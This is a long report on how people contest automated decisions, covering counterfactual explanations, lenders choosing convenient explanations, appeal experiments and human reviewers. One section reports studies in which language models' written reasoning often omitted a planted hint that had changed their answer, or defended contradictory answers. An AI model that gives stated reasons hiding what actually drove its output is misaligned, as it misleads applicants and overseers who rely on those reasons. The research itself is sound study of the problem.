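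The researchers concede that training many models, opening them to queries and reading everyone's evidence would cost money and might expose trade secrets. But they say that an organisation that can't help people contest its decisions should perhaps not automate them.

The value of an explanation also depends on whether an employee or the model makes the new decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that if an employee decides afresh without the model, the reasons for the original refusal have no practical effect on the new decision. They matter much more if the bank reruns the model with corrected data. The employee's decision would also fall outside Article 22, so Marta would have less protection if she wanted to contest it.

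### Mistakes that a counterfactual can miss

Huang and Grote tested the hope of Wachter and colleagues on several kinds of error. For wrong data, they conclude that a counterfactual reveals the mistake only if it happens to mention the wrong entry, as the example of the scorecard with the renumbered street suggested. Marta's counterfactual mentioned her income, but the mistake was in her missed payments.

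Huang and Grote propose showing applicants their recorded data and asking whether it is correct. For a bank that uses 20 items, this is better than any explanation. It works less well for a file with thousands of entries, where Wachter and colleagues' point about searching still holds.

Counterfactuals are better at exposing discrimination, provided that the applicant gets the right one. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a company rejects a job applicant, Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. He can use the first fact to do better next time and the second as grounds to contest the rejection. A program designed to suggest only changes that applicants can make will leave out the second, since they can't change their race.

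Checking thoroughly for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might accept a white man but reject a white woman and a man of another race, so a woman who is not white would see the effect only in a counterfactual that changes both her race and her sex. With five such characteristics there are 31 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Sometimes even the right counterfactual is not enough to prove a case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was the subject of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to fill low-skilled service jobs. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help his case, but someone would still have to show that his illness caused the result and had little bearing on his ability to do the job.

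### Choosing a convenient explanation

Marta's bank can choose among several true explanations, and it has no interest in giving her the one that would win her case. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute over a loan. Explanations can be very useful in cooperative settings, but in adversarial ones, the researchers argue, a bank has so many ways to shape an explanation that it doesn't need to lie.

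Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person in the German Credit data. Explanations also depend on the method used. When the researchers applied four methods to the same model and the same person in an income dataset, one gave great weight to the person's age and another ranked capital gains highest. Each method measures something slightly different, and no fact about the model makes one of them the correct explanation.

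The bank can also change the explanation by changing the comparison. SHAP, a widely used method, explains a person's result by comparing her with a reference group. If the bank compares Marta with all its customers, her low income may seem to be the main reason for the refusal. If it compares her with people who earn about as much as she does, income will hardly matter in the explanation and the missed payments will stand out. In a simple test, Bordt and colleagues shifted almost all the weight from one factor to another by changing the reference group.

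Finally, the bank chooses the model. The researchers trained two models on the German Credit dataset that were right for 76% and 74% of people. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from the first model also worked for the second. On another dataset, explanations from a 96% accurate model were hard to tell apart from those of a 36% accurate model trained on random labels, so a plausible explanation is not evidence of a good model.

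Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the owner's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. An examiner who suspects discrimination, for instance, can submit thousands of invented applications and compare the results by group. This is sound advice for a regulator with staff and access. But the researchers acknowledge that examining a large system can take a lot of resources, and an applicant like Marta has neither the access nor the time.

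### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants question the model as an examiner would, but only a limited number of times. Marta could ask what it would decide with one missed payment, or if she lived in another district. The bank could then no longer pick whichever counterfactual suited it. She could also use facts that only she knows, such as that she paid the phone bill on time.

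The number of questions has to be limited, because someone who can ask thousands could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data from it. Suppose Marta gets ten. She should not use any to find out what her file contains, since the bank can show her. She could use one on each entry she believes is wrong and the rest on characteristics the bank is not allowed to consider. Ten questions would not cover even the 31 combinations of five characteristics, but several applicants could share their results, as the Uber drivers did with their data.

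Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows all her own habits but not which ones matter. They suggest that caseworkers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes help people choose their questions. That would help, but it requires staff, and appeals are already weak because there are too few. Wealthier applicants might also learn from the answers how to present their finances favourably, which would put others at a disadvantage.

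Under the proposal, the bank also runs the program that answers, so a dishonest bank could return false results. A regulator could check for this by comparing a sample of the answers with the bank's actual decisions on the same data.

### What a small lender could afford

A credit union, a small lender owned by its members, might refuse 2,000 applications a year and have one person to handle complaints. Printing the recorded data in each refusal letter costs almost nothing. If one in ten refused applicants reports a mistake and each check takes half an hour, the checks take 100 hours a year. If another one in ten sends new evidence that takes an hour to read, the total rises to 300 hours. That is less than a fifth of one reviewer's year, and the applicants need no lawyer or technical knowledge.

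The lender could also publish its fixed grounds for refusal. In 2022 Sweden's data protection authority fined the payment company Klarna. Klarna's privacy notice had listed the types of data it used, but according to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the authority held that the company also had to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. An applicant who knows these can check whether any of them applies to her.

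Disagreement between models is harder for a small lender to measure. If the lender owns a small model and has someone who can retrain it, training 100 versions is not expensive. It could then spend its limited reviewing time on, for example, the 300 refusals on which the versions disagree most, without waiting for complaints. This would miss errors in the data, because every version uses the same file. A lender that buys scores from a credit agency can't retrain the model and would have to demand the disagreement figures in its contract.

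People who review a model's output also need guidance on how to interpret it. In 2021 Portugal's data protection authority assessed a university's plan to use proctoring software that scored students for likely fraud. The university argued that professors would make the decisions, but it had given them no guidelines for interpreting the scores. The authority thought that professors might therefore routinely confirm the software's results.

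A lender could avoid many of these difficulties by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short table of points. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, recommend such models over explaining complex ones afterwards, and accept that they are sometimes less accurate. On the German Credit dataset, the loss of accuracy seems small. Freiesleben and colleagues' smallest model, a decision tree with at most three questions per applicant, was right for 73% of people, compared with 76% for the best of Bordt and colleagues' models. Part of that difference may be chance, since the dataset covers only 1,000 people.

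An applicant could check a simple model's result by hand, so the lender would have much less room to choose a convenient explanation. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in a dispute. Simple models also make mistakes. The published error rates imply that the three-question tree refused 26 people in the test, 10 of whom were good borrowers.

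Where a fixed rule makes the decision, as in the bank check for South Africa's relief grant, the agency doesn't need any of these methods. It can state the deposit it counted and the limit.

### The case for explanations

Much of the disagreement between these researchers comes from asking different things of an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make a bank reverse its decision, while Huang and Grote ask only what should make it review the decision, for which a serious possibility of error is enough. The German Credit applicant who was 38 short of an approval can't prove that the refusal was wrong, but any sensible lender would review it, and the contradiction takes almost no work to find.

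An organisation that explains a decision also commits itself to an account that others can check, as CK did in her dispute over the Austrian phone contract. If a bank must give Marta a reason, she can compare it with her own records and with the reasons it gave other applicants.

Some critics of a right to explanation would rather have independent experts certify that a model is safe and accurate. Certification would protect applicants from a bad model without any effort from them, and a small institution could share its cost with others. It does much less for people whom a good model gets wrong. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classes as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual reasoning does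 not apply to him. If the model is right about 95 people in 100, an expert can certify that figure without learning that Yaojun is one of the other five. He could point out the error himself, but only if someone tells him that the model's result depended on his diet.

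## Experiments on explanations, appeals and reviewers

Only experiments and fieldwork can show whether people like Yaojun notice a mistake when someone explains the decision to them, and whether anyone then corrects it. Most researchers have instead asked whether people feel fairly treated, probably because they can measure that with a questionnaire. One of these three outcomes can occur without the others. An applicant may find her bank open and polite even though it got her file wrong, and someone else may win an appeal without learning why the first decision went against her.

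### Appeals and the feeling of fairness

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on automated social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals made people rate the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

The design may explain part of this. As *AppealMod* (2023) points out, participants wrote appeals in hypothetical scenarios, and nothing they wrote could change the outcome. This resembles appealing to South Africa's grant tribunal, but it is a poor test of appeals that can succeed. Some participants also objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system, and a reviewer who can only restore one post can't settle those complaints.

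Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their 267 participants each read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank refuses a loan. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases where the program had low confidence, whether Kim could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

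Explanations improved people's ratings of the information Kim received, and a right to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness about three times as strongly as ratings of the information. The employee's checks made no detectable difference to how fair the procedure seemed.

The study offered two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could send new information, but the same system decided again. In the other, a new person decided afresh using the old file. Only the first would let Kim send proof of a mistake in the file, yet participants rated the two about equally fair. Participants were also judging on Kim's behalf, typically in under eight minutes, with nothing of their own at stake.

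A later experiment, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), did find that people value human involvement. Its 223 participants read about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals, and they considered a person working with an AI system more capable and more benevolent than the system alone. The two results may differ because the bank employee in the earlier study saw only low-confidence cases, so a person might never have looked at Kim's application.

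### What job seekers choose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems, eight times each. The researchers varied six features of the systems at random, so they could estimate how much each one raised the chance that people chose a system:

| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
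|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human chooses among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
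| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

The third row shows that respondents valued AI screening before human review almost as much as having a human make every decision, even though applicants whom the AI rejects never reach a human. Respondents may have pictured themselves passing the screening, or simply liked the word "human".

The experiment mainly tested why people want an appeal. If a second review catches half of all wrongful rejections, it corrects the decisions for 5 in every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and for 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%. People who want an appeal because it corrects mistakes should therefore value it much more when mistakes are common, but the value participants placed on it stayed the same to within three percentage points.

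Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people partly value procedure for its own sake. But the description did not mention how well the review worked, so respondents might instead have assumed that an employer with a bad screening program also runs bad appeals. Either way, an employer could earn much of the goodwill with an appeal that hardly ever changes a decision, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that an appeal works.

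### Winning without an explanation

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) is an interview study of real disputes over land deeds in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, and public housing around Boston. None of the disputes involved an algorithm. The 29 Indian interviewees included 20 applicants from the Irula, an Indigenous community, and the 15 Americans included six applicants. The others were mostly officials, lawyers and charity workers.

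One woman near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, was refused priority for housing. She did not want to appeal at first because she did not like to "stir up trouble". Her case manager, who understood the reason for the refusal, guided her through the appeal, and she won. She told the researchers afterwards that she still didn't understand why she had been refused.

The Irula applicants were more willing to contest decisions, especially as a group, but they lost a day's pay each time they travelled to the office. Officials sometimes claimed that an application had never arrived. Some women felt they could not speak well enough to argue with an official alone. Coordinators from a local charity, themselves Irula, went with them and kept asking about the applications. Residents of one village believed that a local leader had put them at the back of the queue for housing because they had not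 supported him in an election.

Krzysztof Gajos, one of the researchers, told Harvard's engineering school that the study challenges computing's deep assumption that explanations are the most effective way to give people redress. The interviews support him on the need for help, but they can't show how people fare without it, because the researchers found many interviewees through the charity, lawyers and case managers. The housing case is also evidence that an explanation matters, as long as someone on the applicant's side can use it.

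In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 21 people who had rented out their homes imagined that Amsterdam's system had flagged them. They wanted to talk to the officials who ran it, know who was responsible for what, and get support from legal advisers and other people it had flagged. Amsterdam had never put the system into use, so their answers reflect expectations rather than experience.

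Carolina Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examined appeals by activists, sex educators and others whose posts or accounts the platforms had removed, and found worrying loopholes. In workshops for *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), people affected by moderation asked for representation, better communication and compassion. One of the paper's examples is Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended while it had a "real name" policy. He had a good idea of what had gone wrong, so he needed someone to accept that it was his name more than he needed an explanation.

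### A field experiment on Reddit appeals

The best experiment on live appeals tested a way to save reviewers' time. *AppealMod* ran a system for four months in a Reddit community of more than 29 million users, where moderators decide appeals from people they have sanctioned. The system asked users for more information before a moderator would look at their appeal, and many gave up. Moderators read only 30% of the initial appeals and fewer than 10% of the abusive ones, yet they granted roughly as many appeals as before.

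In a hypothetical example, moderators used to read 1,000 appeals and grant 60. They now read 300 and still grant 60. The overturn rate among the appeals they read rises from 6% to 20%, although the quality of their original decisions has not changed.

This is the most promising result for an institution with few reviewers, but it does not transfer easily to other settings. The number of appeals granted stayed the same, but that doesn't prove the abandoned ones were groundless, because nobody checked them independently. The extra questions deterred angry users on Reddit, but in a benefit office they would also deter people who share a phone or have trouble reading, and those people lose food money when they give up. An office that asks for more information should perhaps offer help by telephone or in person, which uses up part of the time saved.

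### How often officials depart from a system's result

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. It applied a points formula, without machine learning, to data from registration and a short interview. Staff could change the category, but according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The group said this was because staff had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and assumed the program was objective. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019 after its constitutional court objected to the legal basis.

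As with Uber's fraud flags, a low figure could mean the program was nearly always right. But if it had put even 5% of people in the wrong category, staff could have corrected at most about one in nine of those mistakes.

Officials sometimes catch a program's mistakes. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its staff a computer-generated risk score when someone reports that a child may be in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. They found that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

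This is probably because the staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas a Polish job counsellor had little beyond the answers that the program had already scored. The comparison is loose because the two offices differed in many ways, but it suggests that giving reviewers a second source of evidence helps more than telling them to be sceptical. Uber's reviewers in Kraków had apparently not even heard from the drivers.

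### Whether explanations help reviewers

An explanation comes from the same program as the result, so it is not a second source for checking it. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that common explanations can at most reveal an error somewhere near the case. Experiments suggest that explanations often make people more inclined to agree with the result.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), some participants saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by a large language model. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Those who saw an explanation followed the AI more often overall, largely because they followed more of its wrong predictions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

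*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three kinds of explanation for forecasts about business processes. Two of the forecasts were wrong. Agreement with the AI was highest with counterfactual explanations. Even among people with a low opinion of the AI's accuracy, average agreement rose from 3.16 to 3.48 after they read one, but fell after they read which factors had mattered most. Chance may account for some of the difference between these simple averages. The EU's top court has suggested that counterfactual explanations could satisfy a customer's right to information, but an institution that shows the same explanation to its own reviewer might make the reviewer less likely to help the customer.

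The form of AI assistance can reduce the harm from wrong advice. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal content online and had to pick the legal provision it broke. Some got an AI recommendation with a conventional explanation. Others got "evaluative" assistance, which set out evidence for and against the options and left the choice to them. When the AI was right, 86.7% of answers were correct with the conventional explanation and 82.0% with evaluative assistance, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, accuracy dropped in both groups, but significantly less with evaluative assistance.

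Whether conventional explanations or evaluative assistance works better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, people decide correctly 30% of the time with conventional explanations and 45% with evaluative assistance (both figures are invented). Conventional explanations then do better overall if the AI errs in fewer than about 24% of cases, and evaluative assistance does better above that. Appeals probably contain more errors than first decisions, so a bank could reasonably use conventional explanations for first decisions and evaluative assistance for appeals.

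Neither kind reliably helped people write better reasons for their reports. This matters for appeals because a reviewer who reaches the right result but can't justify it leaves the next reviewer with nothing to check.

Explanations might also warn reviewers about bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation accompanied by a measure of its bias. The paper reports that the bias measures made decisions fairer. But the researchers generated these measures at random, so the experiment shows how people respond to a warning, but not whether a real explanation would warn them in the right cases. The participants were volunteers from a paid survey site, not parole officers.

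### Testing whether a stated reason was the real one

Language models can give fluent reasons for their answers, and an institution could easily paste these into a refusal letter. A person who appeals would then argue against the stated reasons, which only makes sense if those reasons contributed to the result.

Researchers can test this without looking inside the model:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
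2. They ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint has probably changed its answer. Models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason, so the researchers correct for the rate at which that happens.
4. They read the written reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used six kinds of hint to test two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning included it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. Otherwise, the reasoning usually contained an argument for the new answer, as if it had been worked out from the question. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so the detail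 in an explanation is not evidence that it is honest.

Hints of this kind are artificial, and ordinary files may not contain them. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. A model that says yes both times has contradicted itself, and it often supports the two answers with incompatible facts. GPT-4o mini, a small model, did this systematically on 13% of the question pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04% when it reasoned first.

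Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus does very well on one test and poorly on the other. The first test introduces an influence and checks whether the model discloses it, while the second catches only reasoning that leads to a contradiction. The results suggest that a model's stated reasons can be sound in routine cases and still fail when something irrelevant or improper affected the result, which is when a person most needs to know the real reasons. Both tests used models that are now old for the field, and an agency would have to repeat them on whichever model it uses.

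### What this means for someone who appeals

In a hypothetical case, an insurer's language model reads a patient's file and drafts decisions about nursing home care. The file includes a note from an earlier employee saying the patient is "probably ready to leave". The model recommends a refusal and writes that the patient can walk 50 metres unaided. Her daughter proves that she can't. The insurer corrects the entry and reruns the model, which recommends a refusal again, this time because the patient's pain is under control. The note may have caused both refusals, but neither letter mentions it, so the daughter can't dispute it.

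The letter is still useful to her. If a tribunal holds the insurer to the reason it gave, and that reason is false, the refusal has no basis, whatever went on in the model. This works only if the tribunal doesn't let the insurer keep supplying new reasons.

Human officials have the same weakness. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper, argues that legal rules requiring an agency to state its true reasoning have limited effect, because an official's reasoning is also hard to observe. But anyone with access to a model can repeat its decision under changed conditions, which is impossible with an official who remembers the case. The insurer or a regulator could run the file 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the model refused 18 times with the note and 3 times without it, the note affected its decisions, even if all 21 written refusals discussed walking and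 pain.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) found that obstacles to getting evidence frequently determine whether a court claim about AI can proceed. Many cases settle before trial. The access, money and expertise needed to reproduce a system's behaviour are increasingly concentrated in AI companies.

AI might help her in simpler ways. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that the interface that explains a decision could also show claimants the deadline and what further evidence would strengthen their case. It would have to stop short of legal advice, a boundary that legal aid offices already find unclear. This could replace part of what the case manager did in Boston, but not the coordinators in Tamil Nadu, who got applicants a hearing by going with them.

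### Who took part, and what nobody has tested

Most of these experiments presented volunteers with invented cases. The studies of loans, hiring and parole all recruited on Prolific, a paid survey site, and 60% of the people who read about Kim had a university degree. People without internet access or good English, who are among the most likely to give up on an appeal, were largely missing. The experiments covered loans, jobs, holiday rentals, parole and online posts, but none tested an appeal about a cash grant, food or medical care.

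Only the Reddit experiment randomised anything in live appeals. The evidence from poorer countries is even more limited. It consists of interviews in Tamil Nadu, where officials decided without an algorithm, and surveys such as the one of South African grant applicants, which recorded who appealed and won but did not compare kinds of appeal. In the studies of reviewers, participants checked a program's output without hearing from the person it concerned. No one has measured how much a single sentence from the applicant, such as "that was a gift from my sister", improves a reviewer's judgement.

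A benefit agency could fill much of this gap at little cost with a randomized trial. It could send half of its refused applicants the usual letter and the other half a letter that names the recorded fact behind the refusal and asks them to reply if it is wrong. Investigators who did not know which letter each person had received would then investigate every case and count how many refusals were wrong and how many of those the agency had corrected within a month. If the new letter raised the share of refused applicants who got a wrong decision corrected from 5% to 10%, about 435 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. At two hours per case, the investigations would take one person slightly more than a year.
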